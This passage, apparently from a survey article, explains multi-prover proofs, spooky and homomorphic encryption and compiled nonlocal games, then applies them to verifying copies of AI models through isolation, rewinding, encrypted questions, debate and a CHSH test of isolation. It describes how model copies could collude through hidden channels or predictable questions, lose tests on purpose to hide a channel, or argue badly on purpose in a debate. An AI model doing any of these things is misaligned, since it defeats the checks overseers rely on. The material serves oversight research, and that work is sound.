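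A prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so these protocols are sound only against efficient provers. Cryptographers call them arguments rather than proofs. An argument is usually enough for a client who wants to delegate a computation. The client wants to check the result in far less time than the computation takes, and the server should not have to do much more work than the computation requires.

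### Computing on encrypted questions

The first proposals used private information retrieval, which lets a client fetch one entry of a database without downloading the whole database or revealing to the server which entry it fetched. The prover's list of answers serves as the database, and the verifier's question is the number of the entry to fetch.

Homomorphic encryption does the same job more generally. It lets anyone compute on encrypted data and get the encrypted result without the key. A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the client adds a small even number and a multiple of 1,001 to it. One encryption of the bit 1 is 1 + 6 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,064, and another is 1 + 10 + 23 × 1,001 = 23,034. To decrypt, the client divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd.

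A server can add or multiply the two encrypted numbers without knowing the secret number. Their sum is 80,098, which leaves a remainder of 18, so it decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product leaves a remainder of 7 × 11 = 77, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of the bits. XOR and AND, together with constants, are enough to build any computation. But the remainders grow with every step, and decryption fails once they pass 1,001. Real schemes use far larger numbers and have ways of shrinking the remainders.

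### Sending all the questions at once

In 2000 Aiello, Bhatt, Ostrovsky and Rajagopalan proposed a general method for replacing several provers with one, based on an earlier suggestion by Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel. The verifier draws the questions of a one-round multi-prover proof, encrypts each under a fresh key, and sends them all in one message. The prover computes each answer under encryption and returns the encrypted answers, which the verifier decrypts and checks as usual. If this were sound for every multi-prover proof, the verifier could check any claim in NP with one short message in each direction.

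*Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016) reports that the earlier paper appeared in the conference proceedings, but its authors withdrew it before the conference because Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold had found a gap in the reasoning. Encryption guarantees that the answer to one question reveals nothing about another question, but not that each answer depends only on its own question. Two answers can be linked in a way that shows up only when someone decrypts both.

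No-signalling provers can pass the colouring test on any graph, with colours that are random when seen one at a time. The encryption's security therefore does not rule out a single prover cheating in the same way on encrypted questions. Dwork, Langberg and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "spooky", after Einstein's phrase for entanglement, but did not know whether an encryption scheme could allow it.

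### An encryption scheme that allows spooky answers

Dodis and colleagues built such a scheme. Its security rests on learning with errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Researchers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers. In the scheme, a prover who receives questions *x* and *y* under separate keys can return encrypted bits *a* and *b* that satisfy

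$$a\oplus b=f(x,y)$$

for any efficiently computable *f*, except with a small probability of error. If *f* is the AND of two bits, this is the PR box. Two separated classical players cannot imitate the box, but one ordinary computer that holds both encrypted questions can, without learning either of them.

The construction starts from a homomorphic encryption scheme that can compute *f*(*x*, *y*) when *x* and *y* are encrypted under different keys. Applying each key to the encrypted result gives a number. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The two numbers add up to nearly 0 if *f*(*x*, *y*) = 0 and to nearly 500 if *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1. Normally one adds them and then rounds the sum to 0 or 500. Dodis and colleagues noticed that rounding each number before adding almost always gives the same result.

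For example, suppose the first number is 620 and the sum is 503, so the second number is 883. The number 620 rounds to 500, giving the bit 1, and 883 rounds to 1,000, which wraps around to 0, giving the bit 0. The two bits differ, as they should when *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1. If the sum is 3 instead, the second number is 383, which also rounds to 500, so the bits agree. Rounding goes wrong only when the first number lies within 3 of 250 or 750 on one particular side, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

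With this scheme, a cheating prover can defeat the one-round version of the colouring test completely. The attack rules out a security proof that relies only on the encryption hiding the questions, though it does not show that the method fails with every encryption scheme. Dwork, Langberg and colleagues had shown that, for another kind of written proof, the one-round method fails whichever retrieval scheme the verifier uses. The scheme of Dodis and colleagues needs all keys to depend on a common public random string. Their second construction removes this requirement but relies on much stronger assumptions about hiding the workings of a program.

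One response is to look for encryption that prevents spooky answers. Dodis and colleagues showed that encryption nobody can meaningfully modify prevents them, but the prover cannot compute on it. They also built a homomorphic version, but it relies on short non-interactive arguments for NP, which the method was supposed to provide. *Succinct Spooky Free Compilers Are Not Black Box Sound* (Brakerski, Kalai and Perlman, 2017) shows that a security proof cannot justify short protocols of this kind if it only runs the attacker as a program, without looking inside it.

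### When the one-round method is secure

The other response is to keep the encryption and change the proof. In *Delegation for Bounded Space*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum proved that the one-round method is secure if the underlying multi-prover proof is sound against no-signalling provers and against provers that violate the no-signalling condition very slightly.

The argument turns a cheating prover into an attack on the encryption. Suppose a prover makes the verifier accept a false claim too often. Encrypting each list of questions, running the prover on it and decrypting the answers gives a table of answer probabilities. If the table were no-signalling, the prover could not succeed this often, because the underlying proof is sound. So the answers to some group of questions must depend on a question outside the group.

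If the first answer were 0 with probability 60% when the second question is 1, and 50% when the second question is 0, an attacker could use the prover to learn about an encrypted random bit. The attacker would use the encrypted bit as the second question, encrypt the first question under their own key, run the prover on both and decrypt the first answer. Guessing 1 when this answer is 0, and 0 otherwise, would be right 55% of the time. Secure encryption does not allow an efficient attacker any such advantage.

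With longer answers, the difference may be spread over exponentially many possibilities, and the attacker may need a table of all of them to exploit it. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum therefore make a stronger assumption than usual, that the encryption withstands attackers who run for somewhat less than exponential time. The verifier then chooses keys long enough to make such a table useless.

An earlier method by Kalai and Raz is a special case of this approach. They converted ordinary single-prover conversations into one round by encrypting the verifier's first message under one key, its first two messages under another, and so on. This can be seen as a multi-prover proof in which prover *i* receives the first *i* messages. The no-signalling condition then means that early answers cannot depend on later messages, just as in an ordinary conversation.

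The no-signalling protocol for EXP can be scaled down to let a client delegate any polynomial-time computation to a server. In Kalai, Raz and Rothblum's scheme, the server runs in time polynomial in *t* and the client runs in time *n* × polylog(*t*), where *t* is the number of steps in the computation and *n* is the length of the input. The base-two logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so the client's work depends mostly on the length of the input. An earlier version covered only computations that use little memory, because the number of provers grew with the memory used.

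The method cannot cover all of NP in this way, for the same reason that no-signalling proofs probably cannot cover NEXP. Gentry and Wichs also found a barrier to any one-round method for NP. If the prover may choose the claim after seeing the verifier's message, a security proof that uses the attacker only by running it cannot rely on an assumption that one could test by challenging an attacker.

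Dwork, Naor and Rothblum (2016) found that the usual polynomial-time security of encryption is enough when the original verifier uses only a logarithmic amount of memory and keeps no long-term secrets. This case covers problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel.

### Asking the questions in turn

The one-round method cannot preserve the classical value of a game. With spooky encryption a classical machine can win the one-round CHSH game nearly every time, so the game no longer separates classical from quantum behaviour. Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game*, avoid this by asking the questions one after the other:

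1. The verifier sends Alice's question *x* in encrypted form.
2. The prover returns Alice's answer *a*, also encrypted.
3. The verifier sends Bob's question *y* without encryption.
4. The prover returns Bob's answer *b*.

The verifier decrypts *a* and applies the rule of the original game. The last question needs no encryption because the prover has already given Alice's answer and cannot change it. With *k* players there are 2*k* messages, and the verifier encrypts all questions except the last.

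An efficient classical prover cannot beat the game's classical value by more than a negligible amount, meaning an amount that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length. The proof relies on being able to rewind a classical program. After the program sends its encrypted answer, one can save its state, ask *y* = 0 and record the answer *b*<sub>0</sub>, then restore the saved state, ask *y* = 1 and record *b*<sub>1</sub>.

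In the CHSH game, *a* is now fixed, even though the prover can't read it. If *x* = 0, the prover wins for both values of *y* only if *b*<sub>0</sub> and *b*<sub>1</sub> are both equal to *a*. If *x* = 1, it wins for both only if *b*<sub>0</sub> equals *a* and *b*<sub>1</sub> does not. So *b*<sub>0</sub> ⊕ *b*<sub>1</sub> must equal *x*, and when it doesn't, the prover wins for only one value of *y*. Its winning probability is therefore at most

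$$\frac12+\frac12\Pr\big[\,b_0\oplus b_1=x\,\big]$$

An attacker could use a prover that won with probability 0.80 to guess the encrypted bit *x* correctly at least 60% of the time. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can do noticeably better than 50%, so the prover's winning probability is at most 3/4 plus a negligible amount.

The same argument fails for the one-round method because the prover sends both answers together. Changing the second encrypted question can change the first answer too, so rewinding does not produce two answers that belong with the same *a*.

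For general games, Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues build two classical players from the single prover. Bob's list consists of the answers the prover gives after receiving an encryption of a dummy question. Alice knows this list and picks her best reply to it. If the prover won much more often than these two players, its lists would fit the real question better when the prover had received an encryption of that question than when it had received an encryption of a dummy. An attacker could use this difference to tell the two encryptions apart. Finding Alice's best reply takes the attacker time exponential in the combined length of *x* and *a*. This is only a constant factor for a game of fixed size, but for large games the encryption generally has to withstand attackers with more than polynomial time. Many copies of a small game are an exception, so the verifier can still use parallel repetition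 under ordinary assumptions to reduce a classical prover's chance of winning.

### One quantum machine in place of two

An honest quantum prover can reach the entangled value if the players' strategy is efficient. In the CHSH game, it prepares a pair of entangled qubits and measures Alice's qubit under encryption. When *y* arrives, it measures Bob's qubit without encryption. The encryption scheme must support quantum computations and preserve the entanglement between the two qubits. Schemes by Mahadev and by Brakerski do both and are based on learning with errors.

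The quantum prover wins with probability 0.854, which exceeds the limit for classical programs. It cannot be rewound, because measuring for *y* = 0 disturbs the qubit that it would need to measure for *y* = 1. The compiled game can therefore test whether a single device is quantum, without putting two devices more than a kilometre apart. A client could also ask the device to factor a large number, but that would probably need millions of good qubits. In other tests the device samples from a distribution that is hard for ordinary computers to sample from, but checking the samples takes exponential time.

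Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues did not show that 0.854 is also the limit for a dishonest quantum prover. In 2023 Natarajan and Zhang were among the first to prove this. A short calculation gives the main idea. As in the proof of Tsirelson's bound, let *B*<sub>0</sub> and *B*<sub>1</sub> be the operators for the prover's final measurement, with outcomes +1 and −1. Let *c<sub>x</sub>* be the average of *B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>0</sub> in the prover's state after an encrypted question *x*. The squares of *B*<sub>0</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*<sub>1</sub> are 2 + (*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>0</sub>) and 2 − (*B*<sub>0</sub>*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>0</sub>), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

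$$S\le\sqrt{2+c_0}+\sqrt{2-c_1}$$

An efficient quantum computer can estimate this average, although the game never measures it. If *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> differed noticeably, an attacker could use the estimate to learn *x*. They are therefore nearly equal, and the right-hand side is at most 2√2 plus a negligible amount. Without this restriction, *c*<sub>0</sub> could be 2 and *c*<sub>1</sub> −2, so *S* could reach 4 and the prover would win every time. The table shows the limits on an efficient prover in the CHSH game, leaving out negligible errors.

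| Efficient prover | Two separated players | One machine, both questions encrypted at once | One machine, questions asked in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.75 | 1 with spooky encryption | 0.75 |
| Quantum | 0.854 | 1 with spooky encryption | 0.854 |

### General games

Later papers extended the result to all XOR games and a few other families, with a separate argument for each. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (Kulpe, Malavolta and colleagues, 2024) proved the first bound on quantum provers that covers every two-player game. For any strategy an efficient quantum prover uses, its winning probability exceeds the commuting-operator value by at most an amount that tends to 0 as the keys grow.

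The proof starts from an ideal case in which the encryption hides the question perfectly. The prover's state after the first answer, averaged over that answer, is then the same for every *x*. In a finite quantum system, if two joint states look identical on Bob's side, Alice can turn one into the other by acting on her side alone. Two separated players could therefore share the state for one fixed question, and when Alice received *x*, she would transform it into the state for *x* and measure. These players would give the same answers as the single prover, so the prover could not beat the original game's quantum value.

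With real encryption, the states for different questions are indistinguishable only by efficient tests. The prover's quantum system may also grow with the keys, so there is no single system to examine in the limit. Kulpe and colleagues track the averages of products of Bob's measurement operators, which stay meaningful when the system changes size, and use their limits to rebuild a state and measurements. As with the NPA hierarchy, the result is a commuting-operator strategy, so the theorem uses the commuting value. For XOR games this equals the tensor-product value, so using it doesn't weaken the result.

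Games with more than two players raised a further difficulty, because a player in the middle of the sequence receives a quantum state, measures it and passes on what remains. Physicists also knew of three-party effects that do not occur with two parties. Baroni, Leichtle and colleagues (2025) still proved the same limit for any number of players in *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games*.

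### How long the keys have to be

A verifier cannot work out from the limit theorems how long to make the keys. The excess could shrink so slowly that no practical key would be long enough, as Cui, Falor and colleagues (2025) point out in *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games*. In a protocol whose games grow with the input, the verifier also needs to know how fast the keys must grow, since longer keys mean more work.

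Klep, Paddock and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games*, addressed this with a version of the NPA hierarchy adapted to questions asked in turn. For a prover with strategy *P* and keys of length λ, they bound the winning probability by

$$\omega_{\mathrm{co}}(G)+\varepsilon_n+\mathrm{negl}_{P,n}(\lambda)$$

where ω<sub>co</sub> is the commuting value, ε<sub>*n*</sub> is the amount by which level *n* of the hierarchy overestimates it, and the last term is negligible in λ. If some level of the hierarchy is exact, ε<sub>*n*</sub> is 0 and the prover's excess is negligible. For the CHSH game and all other two-player XOR games, level 2 is exact. Cui and colleagues independently reached a similar result by searching for algebraic certificates of upper bounds. They also proved that the excess is negligible for every game whose commuting value the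 first level of the ordinary NPA hierarchy gives exactly. Baroni, Klep and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games*, extended the bounds to any number of players, using a new hierarchy because the two-player version discards information that matters with three.

For games in which no level is exact, the bound is weaker than it looks, because a smaller ε<sub>*n*</sub> requires a higher level and the negligible term can differ at every level. Nobody knows how much a prover might gain for a given key length. The theorems also do not exclude a score between the entangled and commuting values when these differ, as they do in the game that Ji and colleagues constructed.

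Even when a level is exact, the negligible term depends on the prover's strategy and has no stated numerical value. Klep and colleagues explain that calculating a value would require an explicit estimate of how well an attacker with given resources can break the chosen encryption, and following that estimate through the whole proof.

Merkulov and Arnon (2025), in *Computational Bell Inequalities*, summarize the effect of the encryption in a single number κ, which limits how much better than chance an efficient prover can guess the hidden question. In the CHSH game, the rewinding argument then limits a classical prover's winning probability to 3/4 + κ/2, apart from negligible terms. Their method also applies to tests of a single quantum device that were not derived from two-player games. In these tests, a quantity that the verifier can compute but the prover can't serves as Alice's question.

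### Checking quantum computations

The main use of compiled games so far is to let a client with an ordinary computer check the work of a quantum computer. Mahadev gave the first such protocol for a single prover in 2018. Natarajan and Zhang built another from compiled games, and it works with keys as long as the input.

These protocols do not have the full power of entangled provers, because the honest provers behind MIP\* = RE need not be efficient. Compiled games are therefore naturally suited to problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, and to problems in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, for which an efficient prover must be given a quantum state that serves as the proof.

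*A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) allows the compiler to replace homomorphic encryption with any protocol that lets a classical client run a quantum computation on a server without revealing the computation. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) reduces the resources needed for verification so that they grow only slightly faster than the size of the computation. It uses an earlier protocol by Anne Broadbent in which the client mixes real runs with test runs that the prover cannot tell apart. If the encrypted stage goes as planned, a wrong result passes with probability at most 7/9, so the client has to repeat the check to be confident in the result.

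Much less is also known about what the prover does under encryption in a compiled game than about the rest of its work. Kulpe and colleagues show that if a game is a self-test for commuting-operator players, then in the limit of long keys, a prover whose score approaches the commuting value must make Bob's measurements in the expected way. Cui and colleagues list as an open problem whether anything similar can be proved about what the prover does under encryption, or about the quantum state it holds.

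## Which correlation model fits copies of one AI model

Encryption can make one machine behave like several separated provers. Anyone who holds an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any input, can also get several provers by starting the model several times. If the copies run in isolation on ordinary computers, they are only classical provers with shared randomness, and having the same weights does not let them cheat a verifier beyond what shared randomness allows.

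### Weights as shared advice

In the formula for classical players, each answer depends on the player's own question, private randomness, and a string λ that both players had before the questions arrived. For two copies of a model, λ contains the weights and any instructions that both receive. A language model writes by calculating probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. The random numbers used for these draws are private randomness if each copy has its own, and part of λ if the copies use the same ones. Nothing else affects the answers, so the copies' table of answer probabilities is local.

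The argument has three premises:

- The weights and everything else in λ stay fixed from before the verifier draws its questions until both copies have answered.
- The questions are independent of λ.
- Once the questions arrive, nothing passes between the copies, and they share no entangled systems.

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) sets similar conditions for provers who make claims about data. They share a read-only random string, independent of everything else, and do not communicate. The string is uniformly random and model weights are not, but the argument that some fixed string does as well as the average works for any distribution. It also works for any length, and the theorem allows strings far longer than the 16 gigabytes needed to store eight billion parameters at two bytes each. So a proof that is sound against classical provers is also sound against isolated copies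 of any model, even if training has taught them a joint plan for deceiving the verifier.

The second premise is easy to break by accident. If the verifier asks another copy of the same model to make up "random" questions, the weights influence those questions, and the copies being tested may be able to predict some of them. They can then beat the classical value without communicating, as they could in the CHSH game with a shared string that partly predicts Alice's question. The verifier should draw its questions with a random number generator that the model cannot influence or predict.

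### What copies can work out about each other

Copies may be good at guessing each other's answers. Researchers have begun to study this kind of coordination between language models. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), a model is told that another language model has the same list of options and that both score points if their choices match. Some prompts also describe what makes an option stand out, such as being the only one with some property. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sorts the reasons models give in such games, from picking the first thing that comes to mind to picking what the other player would find obvious.

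The classical value already allows for copies that predict each other's answers perfectly, because classical players may agree on their complete lists of answers in advance. In the CHSH game, Bob can know Alice's answers to both 0 and 1, but they still lose a quarter of the rounds because he does not know which question she received.

A copy can also infer something about the other's question from its own. In the test with two camps, a copy that receives a vertex knows that the other has received either the same vertex or a neighbour. The chance of passing that test with a false claim is at most 0.8 for every pair of lists, including lists designed to use this information.

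The limit no longer holds if a question, including the wording, length and timing of its prompt, contains more information than the protocol intends. Suppose the verifier uses one prompt template when both copies receive the same vertex and another when they receive the two ends of an edge. Alice can always answer 0, and Bob can answer 0 when he sees the first template and 1 when he sees the second, so they pass every time on any graph.

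Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so information about one episode's questions and answers reaches every later copy. This is the same as letting provers talk between runs of a protocol, which sequential repetition allows. If passing the two-camps test earns a reward, training may raise the copies' success rate for false claims as high as 0.8, but not higher.

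This reasoning requires fresh questions in every episode. If a verifier reuses a fixed list of question pairs in which each question occurs only once, the copies can learn the list and infer each other's questions from their own. The weights must also stay the same until both copies have answered, because an update after Alice answers but before Bob does could carry her question to him.

### Agreement and truth

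Without random sampling, identical copies of a model give the same answer to the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences between machines. They agree whether the answer is true or false, so a verifier that asks two copies the same question and accepts the answer if they agree gains no evidence about whether it is true.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions. Ten copies that make the same mistakes will agree on every question and be wrong on 10% of them. If ten models made mistakes independently at that rate, all ten would be wrong on only one question in ten billion. With random draws, agreement between copies shows that the model strongly favours an answer, but that answer can be false.

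A multi-prover proof also compares answers, but agreement alone is not enough to pass. Identical copies always pass the half of the two-camps test that compares answers about the same vertex. If the claim is false, though, every list of camps breaks the rule for edges often enough that the copies fail the test at least 20% of the time. Their chance of passing 50 runs in sequence is at most about 1 in 70,000.

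The comparison forces the provers to answer from one fixed list, and the edge rule tests whether that list supports the claim. The test is reliable because every list for a false claim must break the rule often. No such rule exists for a question like "Is this plan safe?" unless someone first turns it into a computation whose steps constrain one another.

### Shared memory and rewinding

If copies can communicate, they may amount to a single prover. One instance that answers both questions in the same conversation has access to the first question when it answers the second. Two copies can pass questions to each other through a shared file, a common memory or a tool that records requests. A search tool that reads from a frozen archive only adds to λ, but a live website where one copy can post and the other can read is a communication channel.

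Asadi and colleagues stress that a verifier can tolerate leakage only if it knows a limit on the amount in advance. Language models can easily exceed such limits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry almost 17 bits, and a note of 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits. If the verifier relied on many simultaneous CHSH games, it would need about 54,000 extra games to offset that note.

A verifier that controls the machine can use one copy of a model as several provers. It saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rewindable interactive proof and shows that it can verify as much as a multi-prover proof. To imitate several provers, the verifier labels each question with a prover's number and, before asking it, restores a state in which the model has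 seen only that prover's earlier questions. Each answer then depends only on one prover's conversation, so the model can do no better than separate provers could.

Guan and colleagues also convert in the other direction, using Babai and colleagues' method of putting one random question to a second prover. If a rewindable proof asks *q* questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most ε, the two-prover version accepts it with probability at most

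$$1-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{q}$$

With ε = 1/3 and 100 questions, this error is about 0.993. Rewinding stops the prover from remembering its earlier answers, so the verifier doesn't need to compare answers and the error stays at 1/3.

The saved state must include the model's random numbers. The guarantee also fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier does not restore, such as a log on another server.

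### Encrypted questions

A client who rents a model cannot rewind it or check that its copies are separate, but can encrypt the questions, and the limits on compiled games then apply. If the questions arrive one at a time, an efficient classical model cannot noticeably exceed the classical value, but if they arrive all at once, some encryption schemes allow the model to reproduce no-signalling correlations.

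Running a large model on encrypted text is slow. In *TurboFHE*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion parameters, took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed 366.4 seconds on one H100 for an input of the same length.

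These times cover only one pass through the model, which is enough to choose one token, and longer answers take far more time. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a system in which the server selects each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the client can go offline. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, each token took 544 seconds on one H100. For Llama-3-8B with 32 tokens of text, Kanpak and Unat project 0.44 hours per token for the slowest operation alone, which refreshes the encrypted numbers so the calculation can continue. At that rate, this operation would take 44 hours for a 100-token answer. A verifier could thus play games with one-bit answers in minutes per round, but an encrypted cross-examination in full sentences would take days.

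Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to read the data, as do Kanpak and Unat. A prover in a compiled game, however, may do anything. Kanpak and Unat note that a known attack on this kind of encryption needs decrypted results, which their client never returns. A verifier that announces who won each round reveals something about the decrypted answers, so it should use a new key for each round.

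### Quantum hardware

Copies running on ordinary chips share no entanglement that could influence their answers, because their programs store and exchange definite bits, even though each transistor depends on quantum physics. If the copies could use quantum devices that shared entangled states, they could win the magic square game every time, and the verifier would need a protocol that is sound against entangled provers, such as Ito and Vidick's.

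The table gives the best possible score in the CHSH game for each arrangement, leaving out negligible errors in the encrypted cases.

| How the copies run | Kind of provers | Best CHSH score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, isolated, on ordinary computers | Classical, with shared randomness | 0.75 |
| One copy, restored to a saved state before each question | Classical, with shared randomness | 0.75 |
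| Copies with a shared memory, or one conversation | A single prover | 1 |
| One copy, encrypted questions asked in turn | Close to classical, if efficient | 0.75 |
| One copy, encrypted questions asked at once | Up to no-signalling, if the encryption allows it | 1 |
| Separate copies, isolated, with entangled quantum devices | Entangled | 0.854 |

### The CHSH game as a test of isolation

A verifier that does not control the machines running the provers has to trust that the provers are isolated. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) describes a working two-prover system for checking proofs that a logical formula has no solution. It warns that a verifier cannot check whether a prover is memoryless or whether two provers are independent, and concludes that such protocols protect against mistakes but are unsuitable when security is needed.

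The CHSH game offers a partial check. This argument is an original proposal, not a published result, but it relies only on the known classical limit. The verifier tells two copies the rules and has them play 1,000 rounds. In each round, it draws two fresh random bits, sends one to each copy and waits for both answers before starting the next round. If the copies run on ordinary computers and cannot communicate during a round, they win each round with probability at most 3/4, whatever happened earlier. Remembering or discussing past rounds does not raise this limit.

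The best isolated copies therefore win 750 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac14}\approx13.7$$

If the copies win 800 rounds, they are about 3.7 standard deviations above that average. The exact probability that isolated copies win at least 800 is about 1 in 9,000, so the verifier can conclude with high confidence that the copies had a channel or knew something about each other's questions.

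The score also indicates how large the leak is. If one copy learns the other's question in a fraction *f* of rounds, the pair can win up to 3/4 + *f*/4 of the time, so a score of 0.80 means *f* was probably about 20% or more. Smaller leaks take many more rounds to detect. With a leak in 4% of rounds, the copies can reach only 0.76, and the verifier needs about 25,000 rounds for equally strong evidence.

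The verifier must not send all the questions at once, because classical players who see many CHSH games together can link their answers across games, as in the strategy that wins both of two games 10 times out of 16. The calculation above then no longer applies to the number of wins.

A score of 3/4 or less does not show that the copies are isolated, because they may have a channel they don't notice or can't use. The verifier can test for this by telling Bob Alice's question in some rounds and checking whether the pair then wins nearly every time. But copies trying to hide a channel could lose on purpose, or use it only for questions that matter to them. So the test can expose a failure of isolation but can't prove that the copies are isolated.

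### Human judgement as an oracle

Even perfectly isolated copies may not be able to prove the claims that people most want to check. Babai and colleagues' protocol turns a computation into a polynomial and evaluates it at random numbers, not only at 0 and 1, which requires an explicit formula for every step. A lawyer's judgment that a clause is fair has no such formula, and she can't extend that judgment to a point between two actual clauses.

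Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that anyone can question but nobody can look inside. A proof method relativizes if it still works no matter which oracle the verifier and provers can all consult. The black box of Fortnow and colleagues shows that the theorem MIP = NEXP does not relativize. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers a result about interactive proofs irrelevant to AI safety unless it relativizes.

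According to Chen and colleagues, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no interactive proof system can relativize for every computation. If the oracle's answers are random and the final result depends on all of them, an efficient verifier can't check enough of them. Chen and colleagues therefore study robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, and oracles that are low-degree polynomials.

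Guan and colleagues use rewinding to reduce the work of checking robust computations. The prover commits to an answer for every oracle call and proves that the claimed output follows from those answers. The verifier then checks a random sample of the answers against the real oracle. If the output can be wrong only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 18 calls fails to catch a wrong output with probability at most 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%.

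In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the oracle was a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many such guesses. For about 67 million guesses, the verifier typically needed 80 calls to the oracle. It finished in about an eighth of the time a direct calculation took, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling about 80 guesses without any prover, so the experiment measures how much computation the method takes and does not show that it is useful for a realistic task.

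Many safety questions are not robust. If one malicious line makes a program dangerous, the correct answer depends on a single judgement among a million. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote protects against one reviewer's mistake, but the dangerous line still accounts for only a tiny fraction of the judgements.

The theorem that MIP = NEXP also assumes that honest provers have unlimited computing power, whereas the protocols of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues need only efficient provers. Real copies that lack the power to compute a proof will fail to convince the verifier of some true claims. The protocol stays sound, but a rejection is only weak evidence that a claim is false. The two-prover system for logical formulas shows that the extra computation can be manageable for some narrow tasks.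 On formulas with up to 250 variables, its verifier was orders of magnitude faster than a standard checker, and its provers took about 150 times as long as the program that finds the proof.

### Copies that compete

A verifier can make provers argue against each other instead of treating them all as possible cheats. In the debate method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which one wins. With ideal play, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and this result does relativize.

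In the original method, a dishonest debater could use a vague phrase in one sense to support one part of an argument and in another sense to support the next. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) found this in *Writeup*, when they had people play the debaters. For example, a debater could claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The second count is right only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, which the first count already included.

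Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater cross-examine a copy of the other. The copy is taken at the moment the opponent made the claim, so it has no record of the later debate. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second count is false, and if it answers that 5 is included, the opponent has counted 5 twice. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends the method from PSPACE to NEXP. As with rewinding, isolating the copies forces a prover to commit to consistent answers.

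The honest debater also has to know which part of the story to attack. Barnes and colleagues assume it knows this because the debaters are copies of each other and so "know everything the other knows". A reader objected in the comments that identical copies may spend their computing time on different things. Two copies working on separate puzzles, for example, would know little about each other's progress. A reply explained that the debaters were meant to share activations (the intermediate results of a model's calculations) as well as weights, which would make them two outputs of one running model.

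Sharing activations would ruin a proof with cooperating provers, because each prover could see the other's question. In a debate, sharing them helps the honest side, because the judge relies on the debaters' opposing interests. The copies under cross-examination must still be isolated from everything that happened after the claim.

Barnes and colleagues suspect that their game, in which copies compete, has no stable best strategy. They illustrate this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of one model and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. Any method that lets teammates match without a secret signal also lets their opponents predict the move. A dishonest debater could also present an argument so long that neither side can find the mistake in it. One researcher, playing both debaters on a physics question, was fairly sure the dishonest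 argument was wrong but could not say where.

Chen and colleagues list three assumptions behind debate: the models have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. Copies of one model are equally able, but having identical weights doesn't make one of them truthful. If training has given the model a reason to get a false answer accepted, the copy that should expose it has the same reason and may argue badly on purpose. A multi-prover proof remains sound even then, because its guarantee covers provers who work together against the verifier.

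## What experiments show about copies used as separate witnesses

Developers already use several language models as witnesses, but they mostly ask them all the same question and count votes. The more mistakes the models share, the weaker the evidence from a unanimous vote. Shared mistakes do not give the provers in a multi-prover proof any new strategies, because classical provers are already allowed to agree in advance on an answer to every question. Researchers have measured shared mistakes on a large scale, but have run few experiments that cross-examine models acting as provers.

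### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Each model answered more than 12,000 questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often they chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time, but the models' mistakes matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random mistakes would match 13% of the time, and the models' mistakes matched 42% of the time on average.

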